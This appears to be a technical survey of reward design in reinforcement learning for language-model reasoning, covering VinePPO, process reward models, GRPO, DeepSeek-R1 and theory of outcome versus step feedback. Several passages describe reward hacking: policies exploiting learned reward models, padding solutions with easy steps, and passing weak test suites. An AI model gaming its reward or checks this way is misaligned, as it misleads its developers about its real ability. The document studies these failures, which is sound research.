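*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested how well PPO's learned value network assigns credit within a rollout. On MATH problems, with a policy of 7 billion weights, the network's predictions differed from the true chance of success by 0.11 on average. Replacing the network with the average reward of several answers to the same problem, used as the estimate at every step, gave an error of 0.15. The network ranked alternative next steps barely better than random guessing. This helps explain why developers lost so little when they dropped value networks.

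VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the network with fresh completions:

1. The policy writes a rollout, and the program divides it into steps.
2. From the start of each step, the current policy writes K new completions. Their average reward is the estimated value at that point.
3. The program calculates each step's advantage from these values and gives it to every token in the step.
4. PPO updates the policy on the original rollout only. The program discards the completions.

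In one of the paper's examples, a model starts with a 40% chance of solving an algebra problem. After it correctly expands a product in its second step, it always succeeds. That step has an advantage of 0.6, and the other four have an advantage of zero. Most steps in the team's data likewise have little or no effect on the outcome.

The sampled values had an average error of 0.03. They are unbiased for any K, so their errors cancel out over many rollouts, whereas a network can be wrong in the same direction every time. Because the completions come from the current policy, the estimates stay up to date as the policy improves.

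The team trained two models on GSM8K and MATH, and gave every method 64 rollouts per problem. VinePPO also sampled extra completions, so comparing methods by rollouts alone would overstate its efficiency. The main comparison is therefore by wall-clock time. VinePPO was usually slower per update but matched the other methods' best accuracy in up to 3.0 times less time. That best-case figure depends on software that generates text very quickly. The timing results are still better evidence of overall efficiency than the figures from *Math-Shepherd* or *Rewarding Progress*, because they include the time spent sampling completions to estimate step values. VinePPO also scored higher on test problems than other methods with the same accuracy on training problems.

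VinePPO's only reward is a check of the final answer, so it is not a process reward model. It uses the completions to estimate how much credit each step deserves. Setlur and colleagues point out that VinePPO measures progress under the policy itself, which they argue produces the same average update as the outcome reward alone. The policy can still learn faster with VinePPO because the updates contain less noise, so it needs fewer of them. Setlur and colleagues also argue that a separate prover would help more, but they base this on their theory and a toy problem, not on a direct comparison in mathematics.

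Later methods such as PRIME tried to get step rewards from answer checks without sampling any completions.

### A likely success is not a correct step

All these methods estimate how likely a model is to reach the right answer from a step, which is different from whether the step is correct. In the pencil problem, a completer that starts from "72 − 60 = 14" might correct the error and answer 6, giving the faulty step a good score. A correct step in a difficult argument can score zero because the completer is too weak to finish the argument.

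Setlur and colleagues accept this difference. They want a reward that helps the policy reach right answers, and note that the policy may have to write trivial or even incorrect steps before it finds one. The chance of success is a sensible score for that purpose, but a poor one for showing a reader where an argument fails.

Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a test for this second ability. It has 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, and a model must find that step or recognise that there is none. The team also counted how often solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step:

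| Source of the problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 3.5% |
| MATH, high-school competitions | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad level | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad level | 51.8% |

Monte Carlo labels count a completion as a success if its final answer is right. This rarely hides a mistake on school problems, but on the hardest problems, about half of the right answers in this sample were reached by faulty reasoning. The labels are therefore less reliable on the problems for which human graders are most expensive.

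Most PRMs available at the time did poorly on the test. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), they generally failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step, and worse than a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, traced part of the problem to the labels. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels were worse at finding errors than PRMs trained on human labels or on the judgements of a language model that read the steps. The team then filtered 860,000 automatically labelled samples, keeping the roughly 40% where the Monte Carlo estimate and the language model agreed on the location of the error. A PRM trained on this smaller set did far better on *ProcessBench* than one trained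 on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgements.

When the same three PRMs chose among finished answers, they performed almost equally well. Best-of-N tests, which had been the usual way to evaluate PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, could not detect this difference. A PRM can pick out solutions with right answers without being able to locate the errors in wrong ones.

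The difficulty persisted into 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low *ProcessBench* scores for a PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels". The paper's method beat a PRM trained with step labels in the same set-up by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on a much larger set of step labels, scored highest overall.

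## Rewards from checked answers, 2024–2026

While some researchers looked for cheaper and more accurate step labels, DeepSeek and other developers of open models used a simpler method. They let a model reason for thousands of tokens, checked its final answer with a program, and rewarded the whole rollout if the answer was right.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as RLHF with the reward model replaced. The replacement is usually a short program that checks the model's numerical answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or runs its code on test cases, and returns 1 or 0. Nobody has to judge the model's answers, and the policy has no learned score to exploit, although the program can have faults.

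### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm most closely associated with this training comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a 7-billion-weight model for mathematics. PPO normally trains a value network about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

1. The policy writes a group of G rollouts for one question.
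2. A checker or a reward model gives each rollout a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
4. Every token in rollout i receives the advantage Aᵢ.
5. The policy is updated to increase the average, over rollouts and their tokens, of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL.

The first part of the last expression is PPO's clipped objective, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

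Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its whole rollout, so false starts in a correct rollout get +1.73 and sound steps in a wrong one get −0.58.

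Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. With one success in eight, the correct rollout gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. With seven successes, the correct rollouts get +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight are right. Groups with no right answers are common on hard problems. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time, and all 64 attempts 53% of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The policy still has to generate the rollouts that are discarded. Step rewards could help here by distinguishing a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one even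 when every final answer is wrong.

The original formula also averages over the tokens within each rollout before averaging across rollouts. Each token in a wrong 4,000-token answer therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token answer. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did considerably worse with its parameter λ at the usual 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted at that token, so PPO no longer relies on the value network's predictions at later tokens. The result fits VinePPO's finding that these predictions are poor, and suggests that GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less compute and tuning, not that it learns better from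 the same rollouts.

### The outcome and step-level variants

GRPO does not require a programmed check. *DeepSeekMath* used learned reward models, built in the same way as *Math-Shepherd*'s, and tried both outcome and step-level rewards. The step-level version normalises the scores from a process reward model (PRM) across all the steps in the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

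The effect is easiest to see with two invented rollouts of two steps each:

| Rollout | Score, step 1 | Score, step 2 | Advantage, step 1 | Advantage, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1.03 | +0.34 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.03 | −1.71 |

If an outcome reward marked A right and B wrong, every token of A would get +1 and every token of B would get −1. The step scores put more of the penalty on B's second step, but they still penalize its first step, which scored as highly as A's. Summing the scores also gives a larger advantage to solutions with many above-average steps, so a policy could gain by padding its work with easy steps.

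The step-level version did better than the outcome version on both GSM8K and MATH. This is direct evidence about training a policy rather than choosing among answers, and DeepSeek took it as a sign that finer-grained rewards help. But the comparison used a model with only 1.3 billion weights. The paper shows the result only as curves on a graph and doesn't count the completions needed to train the PRM. It also doesn't compare either version with GRPO using a plain answer check, the method DeepSeek used next.

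### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because the team suspected human examples might limit the strategies the model could discover.

The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, which a program checked, and to putting the reasoning between designated tags. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or individual steps, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

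Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000, excluding the far larger cost of training the base model.

The rollouts also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work, backtracked and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. One answer check per rollout was therefore enough to encourage useful habits during the reasoning, without anyone marking where they helped.

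It is less clear how much of this was new. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data already included a good deal of written-out reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. As a check, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So the method doesn't depend on training data that contains o1's reasoning, but it seems to need a capable starting model, because DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME in early trials with other models of 7 and 16 billion weights.

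R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. In the last stage it also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer training on these reward models, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but did much better at following instructions and in tests of user preference.

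The paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 with some figures changed. DeepSeek originally reported an AIME score of 71% for R1-Zero, according to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. The journal's figure is 77.9%, according to Nature Asia. In ARC Prize's own test of the early release, R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1 and R1 scored 15%, which supports the broader claim that R1-Zero had lost little by skipping the imitation stage.

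### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in R1's development and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, deciding whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the policy takes more compute and complicates training.

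The team also tried an AlphaGo-style search. They split answers into parts, used a value model to guide each step of the search, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results. They limited the number of continuations from each point to keep the search manageable, but it then got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not train the value model well enough for each round to improve on the last.

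These reasons changed little during peer review. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes the claim that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the revised paper states this claim in nearly the same words.

This passage is evidence against optimising a learned reward for too long, whether that reward scores steps or answers. People often cite it as proof that step rewards fail, but DeepSeek gives no scores for the PRM experiments and does not name the models it used. The reward hacking that DeepSeek documents came from a helpfulness model that scored whole answers. This evidence does not count against methods like VinePPO, which have no learned reward to exploit.

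DeepSeek accepts that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide a search, but mainly concludes that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. It also says that its failures do not show that these approaches cannot produce good reasoning models. The PRMs of the time were also weak on hard problems, so the result is best read as limited to that scale of training and the PRMs then available.

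The length of the reasoning may explain why DeepSeek's two papers differ on step-level rewards. The solutions in *DeepSeekMath* were at most 1,024 tokens long, while R1-Zero could write up to 65,536. A wrong step usually spoils the answer in a short solution, but in a long one the model may try an idea, find that it fails and use what it learned. Penalizing every wrong step would then discourage useful exploration. DeepSeek similarly notes that value networks struggle to predict the final reward from a partial answer, because the model may later revise it.

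### Where answer checks fall short

An answer check rewards bad reasoning that leads to the right answer, which *ProcessBench* found to be common on olympiad-level problems. Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers more likely, and R1's training data included 22,000 of them, with four to eight options each. A policy that guesses blindly among four options will be right in about two of every eight rollouts, and each lucky guess gets the same +1.73 as a real solution. Rewards for the reasoning around random guesses average out over many rollouts, but training will reinforce any trick that makes guesses more successful.

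Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, but the checker rejects one because its answer is written as "1/2" and the reference answer is "0.5". The accepted rollout now gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, so training makes a correct solution less likely. With code, the more common danger is a test suite that passes incorrect programs, as the simple unit tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

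A verifiable reward may take a fraction of a second to compute, but building a reliable one can take considerable work. Programming contest websites do not publish their full test cases, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate new ones. The team threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions.

Some tasks have no usable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were too hard to check automatically. For creative writing, which had the same problem, it relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. For some other tasks, a language model can compare an answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek found this robust for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but much less useful for long ones.

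A check can also be reliable but slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took so long, and R1 improved only modestly on those tasks. It solved 49.2% of the real programming issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base.

### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 80% makes the model far more useful, but pass@100 only rises from 87% to almost 100%.

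*DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, but not pass@k. The team concluded that training had made correct answers more likely without improving the model's fundamental abilities.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found much the same across several model families. The trained models did better when k was small, but their base models matched or beat them when k was large. If training only sharpened existing abilities, it might also remove some, by making the policy stop using approaches that rarely work but are occasionally the only ones that do.

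One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, as judged by a language model. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the judge can spot bad reasoning, and this is difficult on hard problems.

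Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and regularly reset the reference model so the KL penalty would not restrict the policy too much. The trained model solved some tasks on which the base model failed in every attempt.

Both results are plausible given how GRPO works. A group with no correct rollout provides no learning signal, so training can't directly reinforce a solution that the policy never finds. But skills that the policy learns on easier problems may let it solve a harder one occasionally, and GRPO can then reinforce that success. This requires time and problems of varied difficulty, which short runs on a narrow set of problems do not provide. On the present evidence, sharpening accounts for much of the gain in ordinary runs. Longer and more varied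 training can extend the range of problems a model solves, but nobody has shown how far in the largest models.

A model can gain abilities more quickly by imitating a stronger model than through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another to imitate solutions from R1's training pipeline. The first scored 47.0% on AIME and the second 72.6%. Imitation requires a stronger model to copy, however, and DeepSeek notes that going beyond human ability may still need larger-scale reinforcement learning.

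### Reward signals in 2026

DeepSeek still uses answer checks but no longer relies on them alone. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first uses GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Programs and test cases supply the rewards where answers are easy to verify. Length penalties, which differ between the model's three reasoning modes, control how long it thinks. DeepSeek then distills the specialists into one model by training it to match their predictions.

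For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced the usual reward model with the policy itself, which judges rollouts against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no measurements to support the claim of robustness. Because the judge and the policy share the same weights, the judge may miss the policy's mistakes.

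The DeepSeek-V4 training section describes no rewards for individual reasoning steps and focuses more on running and checking rollouts at scale. DeepSeek can now run hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once, which helps with the slow checks that held back R1's training in software engineering. It also found that if a hardware failure interrupts rollouts and the system restarts them from scratch, short answers are more likely to finish, so the policy learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving each token as the model writes it.

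*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) places even less weight on the algorithm. DeepSeek introduced no new training methods for this model and focused on generating many checkable tasks, each with a reference solution and a reward. It attributes essentially all of the improvement to the scale, variety and verifiability of those tasks and environments. This is the developer's own assessment, but it suggests that DeepSeek now sees the supply of good checks as a tighter limit than how each reward is divided among tokens.

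Other open models have used similar mixtures of rewards. According to Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3, the model's rewards came from programmed rules, a language model that compared answers with references, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot AI reported training Kimi K2 with both verifiable rewards and rubrics that the model applied to its own answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about the rewards they use, so outsiders cannot tell whether their strongest models learn from step rewards.

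## How much a reward can teach: the efficiency arguments of 2025 and 2026

Each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts could run to tens of thousands of tokens but received only one score, at the end. Critics of this kind of training argue that one score is very little feedback for so much computation. One version of the argument uses information theory to put an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a score, and another is based on the noise in the updates. Both seem to favour step rewards, but neither shows that step rewards will reduce the computation training needs.

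### Bits per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that something with probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so a one-in-eight event gives 3 bits. A pass-or-fail check has only two results, and the information it gives on average is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the policy's chance of passing. The entropy is at most one bit, which it reaches only when p is 1/2.

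Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model gives probability p. Supervised learning names the right token, while reinforcement learning only checks the model's own guess:

| Chance of the right answer | Label that names the answer | Pass-or-fail check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |

The last row roughly describes an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens. Almost every guess fails, and each failure rules out only one token, so pass-or-fail rewards would be an impractical way to teach a language from scratch.

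On average, a label gives at least as much information as the check, because it also reveals whether the guess was right. These formulas seem to favour the check once p is above one half. At p = 0.7, they give 0.51 bits for the label and 0.88 for the check, but the first figure is the information in one particular label and the second is an average over both results. If the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a label gives 1.16 bits on average.

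In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Identifying one token in a vocabulary takes about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn from the next token, and a model that also uses the context has about 3. As a rough check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has 10¹² weights, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. This also gives 3 bits per token.

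A reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens with one check at the end gives at most 0.0001 bits of information per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an AI agent writes a million tokens per attempt, which raises the ratio to about 3 million. He suspects that reinforcement learning therefore brings narrower gains. Pretraining improved many skills that nobody had aimed for, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers choose to train.

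John Schulman and colleagues tested a practical consequence of the same count in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices, and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B, so rank 1 is the smallest possible addition. One experiment used about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 addition to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has about 3 million parameters, which should be ample capacity for that information. On both MATH and GSM8K, the rank-1 addition matched the results of training all the weights. In supervised training, low-rank additions ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

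This is good evidence that reinforcement learning gives a model little to store, but it does not show how much the model learned from each rollout. *TinyLoRA* reports an even more extreme result, in which a Qwen2.5 model scored 91% on GSM8K after GRPO trained only 13 parameters. But Thinking Machines had avoided Qwen models for its MATH and GSM8K tests because their pretraining data already improves their mathematics. The 91% may therefore reflect what the model learned in pretraining more than what it learned through the 13 parameters.

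An outcome reward usually provides less than one bit of information per rollout. For example, if eight rollouts give the same final answer, checking one of them shows whether the other seven are correct.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Ord warns that his figures are upper limits. A model may learn far less than the limit from either kind of training, so a higher limit does not guarantee faster learning. He also points out that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does.

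This helps to explain why reinforcement learning works as well as it does. Pretraining gives a model information about everything people write, and only a small part of it is relevant to a particular task such as solving equations. A pass-or-fail reward gives far less information, but if the check is sound, all of it concerns the result the developer wants.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows why the number of bits does not limit the improvement. Choosing one of eight finished training runs conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but one bit is enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one.

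The same applies to strategies a model already has. Picking one strategy from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while describing a new one could take thousands of bits. Reinforcement learning can therefore work quickly when pretraining has given the model a reasonable chance of producing the right behaviour, and very slowly when it has not. This fits the evidence that ordinary runs mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

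Having a target for every token does not guarantee more information either. When a model is trained to imitate its own correct rollouts, every token is a target, but the model generated those tokens itself, so the only new information is which rollouts the checker accepted.

The bit count is most useful as a warning about tasks with very low success rates and very long rollouts, but it does not reliably predict how much a model will improve from a given amount of training.

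### Noise, and Jang's correction

Two training methods can receive the same information and still learn at different speeds if one has noisier updates. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang had said that treating every token as a separate action gives noisier updates than treating the whole answer as one action, because variance grows with the square of the length. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrected this on 19 May by comparing the two formulas:

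whole answer: R × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

token by token: Σₜ Gₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ)

R is the total reward, yₜ is the token at position t, and Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from that token onward. The notation omits yₜ's dependence on the earlier text.

If the only reward comes at the end, it follows every token, so Gₜ equals R at each one and the two formulas give the same update. For most language-model training, it therefore makes no difference which formula a developer uses.

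The formulas differ when there are rewards along the way. The whole-answer formula multiplies every token's gradient by the sum of all the rewards, including those given before that token. A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so including those earlier rewards only adds noise.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth one point, and the policy gets each step right half the time. Its expected total is 5. In one rollout it gets the tenth step right but only three of the first nine, for a total of 4. The whole-answer method gives every step an advantage of 4 − 5 = −1, so it makes the correct tenth step less likely. Counting only the rewards from the tenth step onward gives that step an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Among rollouts where the tenth step is correct, the whole-answer method gives it a negative advantage about 25% of the time and zero advantage another 25%. Counting only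 rewards from the current step onward doesn't help the first step, because its advantage still includes all ten rewards.

Jang therefore had the comparison backwards. With true step rewards, the token-by-token formula has lower variance than the whole-answer formula. The quadratic growth comes from the length of the answer and affects both formulas. The variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of tokens, and an answer of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens. Quadratic growth is the worst case, which occurs when the tokens' contributions tend to err in the same direction. If every rollout got the same reward, the pairwise terms would average out to zero.

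Jang expects that good per-token rewards would greatly reduce variance, but says they are hard to produce for language models. Whether an answer is helpful or a program passes its tests usually depends on the whole output. Such tasks have no earlier rewards to leave out, so a developer who wants less noise must estimate the value of half-finished answers, as VinePPO does.

### Four ways to save

Step rewards could make training more efficient by adding information, reducing noise, using failed rollouts or stopping bad rollouts early. A reported speed-up can come from any combination of these effects, and each depends on different conditions.

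A scorer adds information if it draws on something that the answer check does not reveal. A human expert, a more capable model or a program that tests each line can all do this. Marking 100 steps right or wrong could give up to 100 bits, although real labels give less. If 95% of steps are right, a label gives 0.29 bits on average, so 100 labels give at most 29 bits. Marking only the first mistake gives at most log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, which is still several times more than a final check gives.

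Feedback in words can convey even more information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) uses the example of guessing how a coin will land. "Miss" gives one bit, but a comment that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails also helps with later guesses. Ord is more doubtful about numerical partial credit. A 32-bit score can carry at most 32 bits, but he thinks a model might extract only a few useful ones.

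Noise can fall without any new information, if the scorer's estimates are accurate enough to show which steps changed the chance of success.

Failed rollouts matter most on hard problems, where many GRPO groups contain no right answer and so provide no learning signal. With groups of 16 and a 1% success rate, step scores that made all of these groups useful would give the policy nearly seven times as many groups to learn from. But when every final answer in a group is wrong, the answers cannot be used to check whether the scorer ranked the attempts sensibly, so the policy depends entirely on the scorer being right.

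Stopping early saves tokens rather than rollouts. If rollouts are 10,000 tokens long and half of them go hopelessly wrong after 2,000, abandoning those at that point would save 40% of the tokens. The scorer must use little enough compute to run during generation and be accurate enough not to discard attempts that would have recovered. R1-Zero learned to backtrack and correct itself, so stopping at the first mistake could discard the self-correction a developer wants.

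These savings appear in different measures. Early stopping reduces total computation without changing the number of rollouts, while using failed rollouts improves sample efficiency.

### Step scores made from outcome labels

Step scores can come from checking final answers. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. It proves that, with the best possible training, the score estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point. *AutoPSV* then labels a step as a mistake if the score drops there.

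The scorer produces many numbers per rollout, but they can contain only the information about the task that was in its training marks and its starting model. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a rule in information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If a developer trains the scorer on 10,000 rollouts marked right or wrong, the marks contribute at most 10,000 bits about which answers are right, however many steps it scores.

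Developers commonly get around this limit in two ways, both of which bring in information from outside. They can start the scorer from a more capable model than the policy, so that it passes on that model's knowledge. They can also sample more completions from each step, as *Math-Shepherd* did, and each checked completion adds an outcome label worth up to one bit. This second method gets its extra information from extra computation, which any measure of efficiency should include.

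A scorer with neither advantage can still help by making better use of the labels. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) distinguishes the information a learner receives from the information it can use. A policy gradient algorithm typically discards a rollout after one or a few updates. A scorer can learn from thousands of old rollouts that, for example, solutions succeed more often when they define their variables first. It can then credit that step in a new rollout that fails for another reason. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) similarly explains that data efficiency depends on what information a program seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

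This kind of scorer can therefore reduce noise, reuse old results and help with failed rollouts, but it can't teach the policy anything about the task that the outcome labels don't support. A fair test would give the outcome-only method the same checked answers and let it reuse them too.

### What theory says about outcome feedback

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much more data outcome feedback needs. They assume a fixed set of rollouts, each with a known total reward. A learner fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the one whose step rewards best add up to the known totals. It then trains a policy on these reconstructed rewards as if someone had supplied them. With high probability, the fitted function misjudges a policy's expected reward by no more than about

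H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The formula leaves out a constant factor.

The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given state and how often the data contains that action in that state. Suppose a task has ten choices in a row, the data has each one right half the time, and a new policy always gets them right. If each state contains only the current question, every right choice is twice as common under the new policy, so C is 2. The sequence of ten right choices is 1,024 times as common. Earlier theory suggested that the amount of data needed to learn from outcome feedback depended on this much larger ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that it can depend on C instead.

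This is surprising because errors could cancel out. The fitted function might overrate an opening by 0.5 and underrate the ending by 0.5, and the total would still be right. But suppose the data contains two openings, A and B, that lead to the same halfway position. If the function overrates A and underrates the endings by the same amount, the totals for rollouts that began with B will be wrong unless it overrates B equally. An error shared by every route through a position does no harm, because the endings offset it in every rollout.

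Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. Those factors can be large, because the number of rollouts needed to keep the bound fixed grows as H³. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. The bound may be pessimistic, but it still allows for step rewards to help a lot in practice.

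When a model generates text token by token, the state contains everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. In discussing DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller ratio then essentially becomes the larger one. Standard guarantees for step rewards contain the same ratio, so the comparison still holds, but both kinds of guarantee are weak for long answers.

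The theorem also doesn't address most of the decisions a developer has to make. It assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data has already been collected. It counts rollouts rather than computation, and it doesn't analyse PPO or GRPO. Jia and colleagues infer that any experimental advantage of step rewards probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. They may be right, but step rewards that make up for a weak algorithm would still save time and money.

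*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that collects new data as it goes. Its algorithm needs a number of rollouts proportional to H³ and to a related coverage measure. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of rollouts needed grows with d² under step rewards but exponentially with d under outcome rewards, where d is the number of dimensions in the reward function. So whether outcome feedback is nearly as good as step feedback depends on the structure of the task, and nobody knows where ordinary reasoning problems fall between these cases.

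According to the same work, a learner that first fits a reward model to the outcomes and then explores according to it can get stuck collecting data that never corrects the model's errors. In the worst case, no amount of data is enough. The proposed algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together, but this requires solving an optimisation problem that is generally too demanding for practical use.

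### Rewarding the chance of success or the change in it

Automatic step scores often estimate the chance of eventual success. Jia and colleagues show that using this chance directly as the reward for each step can train the wrong policy. They construct a problem in which the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the full reward range.

Suppose a policy can answer a question at once with a 90% chance of being right, or first write five harmless remarks that leave the chance at 90%. If the reward for each step is the current chance of success, the direct answer earns 0.9 and the padded one earns 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so training would favour the padding. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, the remarks earn nothing.

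Jia and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises this second reward, the advantage, also maximises the true reward. If the estimates are exact, this holds for the advantage under any policy, even a weak one. Small errors cause only a limited loss, but it grows with the number of steps and with poor coverage. The failure with raw chances is a worst case, and *Math-Shepherd*'s similar step rewards did improve its policy. Still, a developer who has the chances can calculate the changes with very little computation.

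### Bonuses that keep the goal the same

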